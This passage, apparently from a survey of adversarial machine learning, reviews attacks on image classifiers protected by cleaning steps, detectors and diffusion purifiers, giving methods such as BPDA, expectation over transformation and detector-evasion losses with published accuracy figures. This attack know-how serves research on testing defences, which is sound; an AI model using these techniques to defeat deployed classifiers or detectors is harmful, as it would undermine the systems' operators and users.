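This score is below the threshold of 2.67, so the system keeps the wrong label. To pass the threshold, the classifier's confidence on the rebuilt image would have to be about 99.9%. Images made with $\kappa = 0$ can therefore be hard to detect even when they are easy to correct.

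Vacanti and Van Looveren measure detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE, the AUC was 0.9992 on MNIST and about 0.984 on Fashion-MNIST. On the ResNet-56, it was 0.930 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.888 for SLIDE, so an ordinary image scored higher than a SLIDE image in about one pair out of nine.

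Image damage unrelated to an attack can also produce a high score. Vacanti and Van Looveren also applied the detector to CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, altered brightness and similar damage. Images that the classifier mislabelled because of the damage scored on average 2.9 to 5.9 times as high as images whose labels stayed the same. They propose also using the detector to warn of harmful changes in incoming data.

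### When the attacker knows about the autoencoder

Vacanti and Van Looveren also ran white-box versions of Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE, using gradients that passed through both the autoencoder and the classifier. These attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy on the rebuilt images to almost 0% on all three datasets. So the argument's third claim, that a real attacker could do no better than the one in the test, is false for the autoencoder's corrections.

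These attacks had little effect without the autoencoder, when the ResNet-56 still labelled 90.6% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 92.3% of the SLIDE images correctly. Vacanti and Van Looveren point out that the detector can catch many of the attacks because the labels before and after rebuilding disagree. The detector's AUC stayed above 0.97 on MNIST, but fell to 0.854 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.872 for SLIDE on Fashion-MNIST, and to 0.767 and 0.727 on CIFAR-10.

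When the system flags an image, it uses the label of the rebuilt version, which the attack has made wrong. Ignoring the flag would usually have given the right answer, so detection is useful here only if the system rejects flagged images or passes them to a person. The white-box results cover the rebuilt label and the score separately, so they do not include an accuracy for the complete system.

The white-box attack was also optimised only to change the label of the rebuilt image, not to keep the detection score low, so the AUCs of 0.767 and 0.727 apply only to an attacker who ignores the detector. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would look for an image that gets the same wrong label before and after rebuilding. The two sets of probabilities could then agree, the score would be low, and the system would keep the wrong label. The attacker could add the score to the loss, since its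 gradients are also available. These results don't show whether small perturbations would be enough.

Vacanti and Van Looveren took white-box adversarial images made for the fully trained autoencoder and passed them through a copy saved earlier in its training. Accuracy rose from almost 0% to 67.6% for Carlini-Wagner and 73.9% for SLIDE. They suggest combining several saved copies, or autoencoders of different designs, in a weighted vote with the classifier, so that an attacker would have to find one perturbation that fools the majority.

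After the swap, the attacker again does not know the defence, because the attack never used the earlier copy's gradients. If $\kappa$ was 0 here too, the attack also produced the kind of images least likely to transfer between networks. A harder test of the vote would use a higher $\kappa$ and compute gradients through all the saved copies at once.

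## Attacks computed through the cleaning step

The white-box attacks on Vacanti and Van Looveren's autoencoder succeeded because they used the gradients of both the autoencoder and the classifier. Against any preprocessing defence, an attacker can likewise look for an image $x$ that fools the cleaning step $g$ and the classifier $f$ together, $f(g(x))$, instead of one that fools the classifier alone.

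In the two-pixel linear classifier, a cleaning step that shrinks every change by 10% restores the correct label to images that Carlini-Wagner makes for the bare classifier with $\kappa = 0$. If the attack is computed through this step, a change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ reduces the correct class's lead of 1 by $0.9(3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2)$. The gradient's length falls from 5 to 4.5, so the smallest successful change grows from 0.2 to $1/4.5 \approx 0.222$. Testing on the finished images would therefore show full recovery, although an attack through the cleaning step needs a perturbation only 11% longer. A step that halved every change would only double the required length to 0.4.

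### Cleaning steps with usable gradients

If every operation in the cleaning step is differentiable, the attacker can use an existing attack unchanged. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the robust sparse Fourier transform this way. The transform is a defence against attacks that change only a few pixels. Like JPEG compression, it breaks an image into coarse and fine patterns, but it keeps only the strongest ones. Its designers trained the classifier on images compressed this way.

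The designers had attacked a base classifier and then compressed the resulting images. They reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST against attacks that could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues thought this improbable, because earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels can alter which digit a person sees.

They rewrote the transform in a library that computes gradients automatically and ran Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on the transform and classifier together. The median successful attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with the 15 that Carlini and Wagner reported for an undefended network. The two networks differ, so the comparison is approximate, but it gives no sign that the transform added robustness.

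APE-GAN, which cleans images with a network trained to make adversarial examples look ordinary, failed against the L2 attack. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) reached a randomly chosen target class on every image. APE-GAN increased the mean distance between the attacked images and the originals from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. Even a distance of 0.72, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, changes each value by only about three levels out of 255. The cleaned images were about a third further from the originals than the attacked images, so the cleaning network amplified the perturbation.

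### Supplying a gradient for rounding

JPEG compression and colour rounding have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such defences. The attack runs the real defence when it computes the classifier's output, but replaces it with a similar, differentiable function when it computes the gradient.

A cleaning step should leave ordinary images nearly unchanged, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input. Its derivative is 1. The attack therefore computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one:

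$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth, and the correct class then leads by $6.2 - 10u$, where $u$ is the rounded value. The pixel starts at 0.52. An attack on the undefended classifier pushes it just past 0.62, but rounding returns it to 0.6 and restores the correct label. The next table shows a BPDA attack that moves the pixel by 0.02 per step.

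| Pixel | After rounding | Lead of correct class | True gradient of the lead | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.54 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.66 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0 | −10 |

Most steps don't change the lead, but the BPDA gradient keeps pointing in the right direction until the pixel crosses the next rounding threshold. The smallest change that works is 0.13, compared with 0.10 for the classifier without the cleaning step.

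The attack must still run the real defence on the forward pass. If it used the identity on both the forward and backward passes, it would be attacking the bare classifier again and would stop at 0.62. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defence on both passes failed completely against one defence and worked far less well against another. BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly inexact.

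Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to re-test Guo and colleagues' five input transformations on ImageNet. They first used a different classifier, InceptionV3, to reproduce the original result that the best transformations preserve over 60% accuracy. They then chose an attack for each transformation.

| Transformation | Obstacle for the attacker | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | random choices | average the gradient over many random crops |
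| JPEG compression, colour rounding | zero gradient | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variation minimisation, quilting | both | BPDA, averaged over random choices |

Against the strongest transformation, the attack made the classifier output a randomly chosen target class for every image, and accuracy fell to 0%. Each perturbation's L2 length was at most 1% of the image's, the smallest limit that Guo and colleagues had considered.

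On the backward pass, the identity is a poor substitute for a defence whose output looks nothing like its input. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced the jumps from zero to one with gradual slopes. BPDA reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, where the defence's designers had measured 50% with their own attack.

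The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The designers had generated their training images with the weaker attack, so the training had not made the network robust to the stronger one.

### Substitutes for secret weights

A defender can also keep the weights of the cleaning step secret. *MagNet* (2017) describes a defence that puts detectors and a cleaning step, called a reformer, in front of an unchanged classifier. The detectors reject images that look unlike ordinary ones, and the reformer moves the remaining images closer to ordinary ones. The defender trains both without adversarial examples. *MagNet* claims protection only against attackers who know the classifier and know that the defence is in use, but do not have the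 defence's weights. The defender trains several reformers and picks one at random to make the defence harder to predict.

Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own to stand in for the defender's 16. They then looked for images that would get past all of their substitutes at once, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(R_j(x'))_i - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\, -\kappa\Big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

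Here $R_j$ is a substitute reformer, $D_j$ is the score from a substitute detector and $\tau_j$ is the score above which that detector rejects an image. The middle term is the usual margin between logits, computed after cleaning. The last term is positive whenever a detector would reject the image. The search adjusts the weights $c$ and $d$ together.

To allow for differences between the substitutes and the real defence, Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 1 and made their detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%. The resulting images defeated the real defence 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Their mean L2 distance from the originals rose from 1.64 without the defence to 2.25 on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had not tuned the number of autoencoders or the other settings, so smaller perturbations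 may be possible.

### Getting past a detector

The last term of the MagNet attack shows what a detector adds to the attacker's task: the image must fool the classifier and also look acceptable to the detector. In a study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, also used a method that needs no second weight. They treated "adversarial" as an extra class, with the logit

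$$\big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_i Z(x)_i$$

where $Z_D(x)$ is positive if the detector considers the image adversarial. Suppose the classifier's logits are 4, 2 and 1. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets a logit of 6 and wins. If the score is −0.25, the extra logit is 3 and the first class wins. An ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on this enlarged set of classes succeeds only when the target beats every real class and the detector accepts the image. Carlini and Wagner made the formula mostly linear so that a single value of $c$ would work throughout the search.

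They defeated all ten detectors. The table gives mean L2 distances for three of them.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class in a retrained classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The best of the ten nearly doubled the distance on CIFAR-10, and several added nothing.

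The detector that examines inner layers had caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against Carlini-Wagner images, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. Another detector worked on MNIST because attacks often brighten pixels at the edge of the picture, which are almost always black in real digits. An attacker can evade it by leaving those pixels unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 the attacked and ordinary images did not differ in this way.

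### Thirteen defences, thirteen attacks

Designers responded to these results by attacking their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues reported that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and found a stronger attack on every one. The designers of twelve agreed that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

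The table shows five of the re-tests on CIFAR-10. The L-infinity budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy reported by designers | Accuracy in re-test | What the new attack did differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.2% | averaged gradients over 20,000 random changes to the image |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | removed a numerically unstable calculation and tried each wrong class in turn |
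| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% | took larger steps, ran longer and added a different kind of attack |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | computed gradients through the defence's mixing of images |
| Classifier with adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% | concentrated on one wrong class instead of raising every detector's score |

Mixup inference averages the classifier's outputs over mixtures of the input and other images. The classifier alone was 42.5% accurate under attack, and mixup inference added about one percentage point.

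Reusing an attack that had worked on a similar defence was often not enough. ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image, had 35% accuracy when its designers attacked it with BPDA. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions, accuracy fell to 15%.

One of the thirteen defences detected adversarial images by adding noise and watching how the logits changed. Carlini-Wagner images were easy to catch because they lie close to the decision boundary. Projected gradient descent had the opposite problem and produced images that the classifier labelled too confidently. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a small perturbation that gave the image the same logits as an ordinary picture from another class. The designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%, but the basic detector caught only 17% of these images. When the attack also averaged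 over the noise, the detector caught none.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. Their results show that no fixed attack is enough, so a defence that does well under AutoAttack still needs testing with an attack designed for it. The results leave open whether a program could design such an attack.

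### When the gradient test is broken

A test can compute gradients through the full defence and still give a false result if the code contains an error. Sabre, a cleaning step presented at a leading computer security conference in 2024, had an apparent accuracy of about 89% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced this accuracy to 0% by changing one line of code.

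The original test had used BPDA on a defence that was already differentiable, and so replaced a useful gradient with a worse one. Sabre's designers then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each of them.

| Problem in the released code | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA replaced a usable gradient | removed BPDA | 0% |
| A rounding function had a gradient pointing the wrong way | added BPDA | 0%, on a network Carlini trained |
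| Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Steps along the gradient raised accuracy | reversed the steps | 4% |

The faulty rounding function was meant to have a small slope between its jumps so that the gradient would not vanish, but the slope had the wrong sign. As a pixel value rose, the output fell slightly until the next jump, so the gradient led the attack away from adversarial examples.

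On MNIST, the second version of Sabre turned every pixel black or white, and Carlini's attack succeeded on only 21% of images. This kind of rounding protects MNIST, but Sabre added nothing to it, since an earlier study had found an attack success rate of 13% against the rounding alone.

Two results in the original paper already suggested that its evaluation was flawed. It reported about 93% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image completely grey. On a speech dataset, some attacks appeared to raise accuracy above normal. Carlini gave GPT-4 a published checklist and screenshots of the paper, and the model identified both problems. Spotting such warning signs can evidently be automated, though it is much easier than designing an attack.

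Sabre's designers replied that attacks tailored to their defence were outside the paper's scope and gradient-free attacks outside its threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them, so a defence against white-box attackers must withstand gradient-free attacks too.

A gradient-free attack exposed a similar error in CLIPure. The network CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding, a list of numbers representing the image, with the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a dog". *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) cleans the embedding instead of the pixels. One version, CLIPure-Cos, repeatedly adjusts the embedding to be more similar to that of a caption with no class name. The paper reported 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 71.7% for an earlier purification method.

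Each adjustment in CLIPure-Cos follows a gradient, so an attack through the cleaning step needs the gradient of a gradient. PyTorch records the information needed for this only if the programmer turns on an option, which Zhang and colleagues had left off. They had also run only the gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack. In a revised version of the paper, they added Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in the set, and the accuracy of CLIPure-Cos fell to 3.3%, compared with 4.1% for CLIP without any defence.

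The other version, CLIPure-Diff, uses a generative model and kept 74.6% accuracy under Square Attack. With BPDA, its accuracy fell to 0.1%. The correction's closing summary still calls it "exceedingly robust", which can be true only against attackers who lack useful gradients.

The corrected comparison with other defences is also doubtful, because it gives two adversarially trained versions of CLIP the same 95.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They scored 77.7% and 79.6% in the paper's earlier results. The new test may have loaded the ordinary CLIP weights by mistake, which would explain why both networks did so badly under attack. Another purification paper, *MANI-Pure* (2025), lists CLIPure at 59% under BPDA and 64% under AutoAttack, with a different CLIP network. If those tests reused the original code, they may contain the same error.

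### What secrecy is worth

Defenders can reply that real attackers rarely have a system's weights, and attacks are harder without them. With full access to an undefended MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack had to change images by a mean L2 distance of 2.05. When they built the images on a substitute network trained on different data, the attack needed a distance of 5.1 and succeeded 98% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time.

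This protection, however, comes from hiding the classifier rather than from the defence in front of it. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the transfer test on classifiers retrained with an extra class for adversarial images, the distance rose only from 5.1 to 5.3. A defender who can keep the weights secret gets most of the benefit without a detector. Hiding only the defence protects less. For the detector that examines inner layers, 84% of low-confidence images made with a substitute detector also fooled the real one. For high-confidence images, which had 28% more distortion, the rate was 98%.

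Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, and mention that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works. But they argue that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and submit images to it. Square Attack defeated CLIPure-Cos just by submitting images.

CLIPure-Diff's 74.6% is better evidence that secrecy helps, because attackers without gradients did much worse than those with them. But CLIPure-Diff's cleaning step adds random noise, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomised defences. CLIPure also uses publicly available CLIP weights, so an attacker could build a close copy of the defence.

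### Training the cleaning step against the full attack

Designers can also train the cleaning step to resist attacks computed through it. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) showed the need for this by placing existing cleaning networks in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacking both together. The cleaning networks often made the classifiers less robust than they were alone.

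These cleaning networks had learned from adversarial images made against the classifier only. Such images don't change as the cleaning network does, so it never learns to resist attacks on itself. In one white-box test, the attacked images had an average L1 distance of 7.51 from the originals, and cleaning increased this to 18.68.

Zhou and colleagues retrained two of the cleaning networks on adversarial images computed against the cleaning network and classifier together. This improved robustness but did not fully remove the harm. They then developed a method that generates new attacks throughout training, choosing the perturbations that most change the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. The cleaning network learns to keep those outputs close to their values for the original image and to reproduce the original pixels. Training changes only the cleaning network's weights, so a defender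 can reuse it with other classifiers.

Zhou and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the loss of robustness compared with earlier cleaning networks. But showing that the cleaning network adds protection also requires it to outperform the adversarially trained classifier alone under an equally strong white-box attack.

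## Purifiers that use generative models and random noise

An attacker who computes an attack through a cleaning step has to predict what the step will do to the image. A defender can make this harder by randomizing the step, so that it runs with different random choices from those the attacker prepared the image against. Diffusion purifiers combine this randomness with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images.

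### One image, several results

With a random purifier, a classifier can label the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so accuracy under attack depends on how many times the tester runs each image. If an attacked image gets the right label 90% of the time, average accuracy on that image is 90%, but worst-case accuracy over ten submissions, the probability that all ten labels are right, is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

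Over a whole test set, the gap between average accuracy and the share of images labelled correctly on every run depends on how the failures are spread across images. If a purifier always succeeds on 90% of the images and always fails on the rest, both figures are 90%. Real purifiers also fail on some images in only some runs. In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) ran the purifier DiffPure ten times on each ordinary CIFAR-10 image. Average accuracy was 90.0%, but the classifier labelled only 73.7% of the images correctly on all ten runs.

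In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that worst-case accuracy matters wherever an attacker needs to succeed only once, as when trying to log in. Under their attack, 46.3% of images purified by DiffPure were classified correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Judging each image by a single run overstated robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points.

The defender can purify each image several times and use the most common label. With 11 runs and two possible labels, the vote is correct 99.97% of the time if each run has a 90% chance of being correct, but only 25% of the time if each run has a 40% chance. Voting therefore helps only if the attacker cannot make most runs fail.

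### Averaging gradients over random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard way to attack a random defence. The attacker runs the defence $N$ times on the current image and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(g_i(x)), y)$$

Here $g_i$ is the cleaning step with its $i$-th set of random choices. If three runs give gradients of 3, 2 and −1 for a pixel, the average is 1.33 and the attack brightens the pixel. An attack that used only the third run would darken it. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of $N$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs.

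Wang and colleagues point out that averaging can also cancel useful gradients. If half the runs give a gradient of 3 and the other half −3, the average is zero, but moving the pixel either way would raise the loss on half the runs. That may be enough for an attacker who can resubmit the image. Wang and colleagues' attack, DiffHammer, looks for the largest group of runs that one perturbation could fool and gives those runs more weight. To save time, it computes the gradient through only one representative run of the purifier.

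### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure first shrinks the image slightly and adds random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

The diffusion model then estimates the noise and removes a little of it at a time, usually adding some fresh noise at each step. The classifier labels the result.

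Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes attacked and ordinary images statistically harder to tell apart. Too much noise also erases the object in the picture, so the defender needs an intermediate value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times the size of a perturbation of 8/255.

However, the noise does not fully hide the perturbation. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, or 1.65 after the shrinking. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 along any single direction, so the perturbation is about five times as large as the noise along its own direction. A carefully chosen perturbation can therefore still influence the denoising.

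Collaert and colleagues measured how the amount of noise affects DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first column gives the number of noising steps, and the others give accuracy averaged over ten runs. The projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini-Wagner attacks target the classifier alone, while DiffHammer targets the purifier and classifier together.

| Noising steps | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DiffHammer |
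|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.5% | 91.1% | 93.2% | 17.8% |
| 80 | 91.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 39.7% |
| 130 | 87.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% | 41.8% |
| 150 | 85.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% | 41.7% |

A designer who tuned the purifier on the grey-box tests would choose 50 steps, which is by far the most vulnerable setting when the attacker knows about the purifier.

### Why early tests were too generous

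Computing an exact gradient through DiffPure means backpropagating through every denoising step. Standard backpropagation stores the intermediate results of each step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. They reported that DiffPure beat adversarially trained classifiers under AutoAttack by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the randomness of diffusion purifiers has raised concerns about gradient masking in tests of their robustness.

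In practice, the adjoint method gives only approximate gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) attributes unreliable early results partly to approximations that saved memory or bypassed the diffusion process. *DiffAttack* (2023) also identifies vanishing and exploding gradients as an obstacle.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) re-examined these tests and recommended a more reliable procedure. In its surrogate method, the attacker computes gradients through a shortened purifier with fewer, larger steps. In Collaert and colleagues' tests of DiffPure, for example, the defender's purifier takes ten denoising steps and the attacker's copy takes five.

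Checkpointing gives exact gradients with little memory by storing only the image after each denoising step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier checkpointing program they examined. Some used too few random runs per gradient. Rounding could also make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. For purifiers that use the input to guide the denoising, the programs omitted part of the gradient.

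The last of these errors, similar to the one in CLIPure-Cos, had a large effect on the results for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing gradient restored and 128 runs per image, worst-case accuracy was 2.73% and majority-vote accuracy was 25.78%.

### One purifier, re-tested

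The next table gives results from several tests of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Liu and colleagues' figures come from Kassis and colleagues' comparison.

| Testers | When an image counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | right on one run | 62.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | right on one run | 48.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | right on all 20 runs | 56.3% |
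| Kassis and colleagues | right on all 20 runs | 30.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | right on all 10 runs | 22.7% |
| Collaert and colleagues | right on all 10 runs | 17.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | right on all 10 runs at every step of the attack | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | right in a majority of 10 runs | 39.5% |

The tests used classifiers of two sizes and different numbers of attack steps, so small differences between their results mean little. But correcting the gradients lowered accuracy by 14 points in the one-run test and 25 points in the 20-run test. *ADBM* (2024), which also used exact gradients and many random runs, reported 45.8%, close to Kassis and colleagues' one-run figure.

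The 17.2% comes from an unusually harsh test. Kassis and colleagues checked ten new runs after each of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first failure, so an image had up to 1,000 chances to fail. An image that fails on one run in 200 has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs. Collaert and colleagues submitted each finished image ten times and still got 17.7%, so the low accuracy doesn't depend on this stopping rule.

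Kassis and colleagues dispute Wang and colleagues' explanation of why averaged gradients fail. They argue that because the denoiser is a neural network, an attacker with exact gradients can steer it towards producing an image of the wrong class. The attacker would then not need to pick out vulnerable runs, because the attack can make more runs vulnerable. Their results only partly support this. With corrected gradients and a majority vote, DiffHammer left DiffPure with 38.3% accuracy and ordinary AutoAttack left it with 39.5%, a difference of three images out of 256. In the worst-case test, however, DiffHammer left it with 10.2% and AutoAttack with 17.2%. Kassis and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance, but chance would not usually produce a gap this large, which is 18 images.

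Majority voting protected DiffPure better against attacks with a norm limit than against another attack by Kassis and colleagues, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits a measure of perceived difference instead of a norm. This attack reduced majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with 128 runs per image. *TARO* (2026) used the same attack on another version of DiffPure and measured 0.0% accuracy. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because the attack can change pixel values by more than 8/255.

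### FlowPure: learning to reverse a particular attack

DiffPure's designers did not train it on any attack. Collaert and colleagues instead trained two versions of their purifier, FlowPure, on pairs of attacked and original images, with one version learning from PGD images and the other from Carlini-Wagner images. For an attacked image $x_0$ and its original $x_1$, training uses points on the straight line between them:

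$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At each point, the network learns to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$, which is the perturbation with its sign reversed. FlowPure cleans an image by following the predicted direction in ten steps. If an attack has raised a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53, the ideal prediction is −0.03, and each step lowers the pixel by 0.003.

Collaert and colleagues trained the PGD version on perturbations with limits between 0 and 0.05, so some training images were almost unchanged. For the Carlini-Wagner version, they varied the constant $c$ from 0 to 2, the confidence parameter $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 and the number of iterations from 1 to 50. They skipped the search for $c$ to save time. Neither version uses randomness, so average and worst-case accuracy are the same.

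A third version, called Gaussian, is trained to turn noise into images, without using adversarial examples. Like DiffPure, it adds noise to the input and then removes the noise. It also adds more noise during the ten cleaning steps.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD and Carlini-Wagner target the classifier alone, while BPDA and DiffHammer target the purifier and classifier together. BPDA replaces the purifier's gradient with an approximation. Where there are two figures, the first is the average accuracy over ten runs and the second is the share of images classified correctly in all ten. The L-infinity budget for PGD, BPDA and DiffHammer is 8/255.

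| Purifier | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | BPDA | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.04% | 0.0% | – | – |
| FlowPure, PGD | 96.0% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| FlowPure, Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 87.3% | 94.4% | 23.4% | 1.1% |
| FlowPure, Gaussian | 89.6% / 74.6% | 88.8% / 72.8% | 89.4% / 74.3% | 74.0% / 46.1% | 43.1% / 21.9% |
| DiffPure | 90.0% / 73.7% | 89.1% / 72.3% | 89.8% / 73.8% | 71.7% / 41.4% | 40.6% / 17.7% |

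The version trained on Carlini-Wagner images recovers almost all of the classifier's accuracy under that attack without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. But when the attacker computes gradients through the purifier, accuracy falls from 94.4% to 1.1%. The Gaussian version loses more accuracy on ordinary images but is much harder to attack directly.

The Carlini-Wagner test was also easy. Collaert and colleagues ran the attack in Foolbox with $\kappa = 0$ and 50 iterations for each of nine values of $c$. This allows at most 450 gradient computations per image, whereas Foolbox 3 allows 90,000 by default. The attack was still strong enough to cross the decision boundary, since it left the undefended classifier with zero accuracy. But with DiffPure or the Gaussian version, the classifier was almost exactly as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones, so most of its errors under Carlini-Wagner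 came from damage the purifier did to the images. A higher $\kappa$ would have tested the purifiers more severely without requiring the attacker to know about them.

### Poor transfer from Carlini-Wagner to other attacks

FlowPure defended poorly against PGD when trained on Carlini-Wagner images. This weakness is clearest on CIFAR-100, where the classifier alone labels 80.7% of ordinary images correctly.

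| FlowPure version, CIFAR-100 | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| Trained on Carlini-Wagner | 28.7% | 75.5% |

Collaert and colleagues suggest that a purifier learns something more general from removing PGD's perturbations because they are larger and more spread out than Carlini-Wagner's. Carlini-Wagner's perturbations are small and specialised, which also makes them harder to detect. The length of FlowPure's first predicted step separated PGD images from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but it worked less well on Carlini-Wagner images.

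Collaert and colleagues also ran the four attacks from AutoAttack on the bare CIFAR-10 classifier. Under the L2 version of APGD, the purifier trained on PGD did worse than the one trained on Carlini-Wagner, with 16.4% accuracy compared with about 52%, probably because the Carlini-Wagner training images also contained L2 perturbations. Under the L-infinity version of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accuracy was only 65% to 68% with either purifier.

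Both versions kept over 91% accuracy under FAB in either norm. Like Carlini-Wagner, FAB is a minimum-norm attack, so its images are easy to repair. The Gaussian version kept between 88% and 90% accuracy under all eight attacks.

Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of the purifiers they tested is practical against an attacker with full gradients. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to attackers who don't know about the purifier, whom they consider more realistic. That would justify using the 94.4% figure for a system whose purifier stays secret, but the results for PGD and Square Attack show that accuracy can still fall sharply if such an attacker uses a different method.

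### Fixing the random choices

Random defences are expensive to test because each gradient needs many runs. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, avoid this by fixing the purifier's random numbers and giving them to the attacker. Their purifier moves the image towards nearby images that a denoising network considers typical. It adds noise to the image, denoises the result and measures how far it lands from the starting point. With $D$ as the denoiser and $\sigma$ as the noise level, it minimises

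$$R(x;\sigma) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - D(x+\sigma\epsilon)\|_2^2\big]$$
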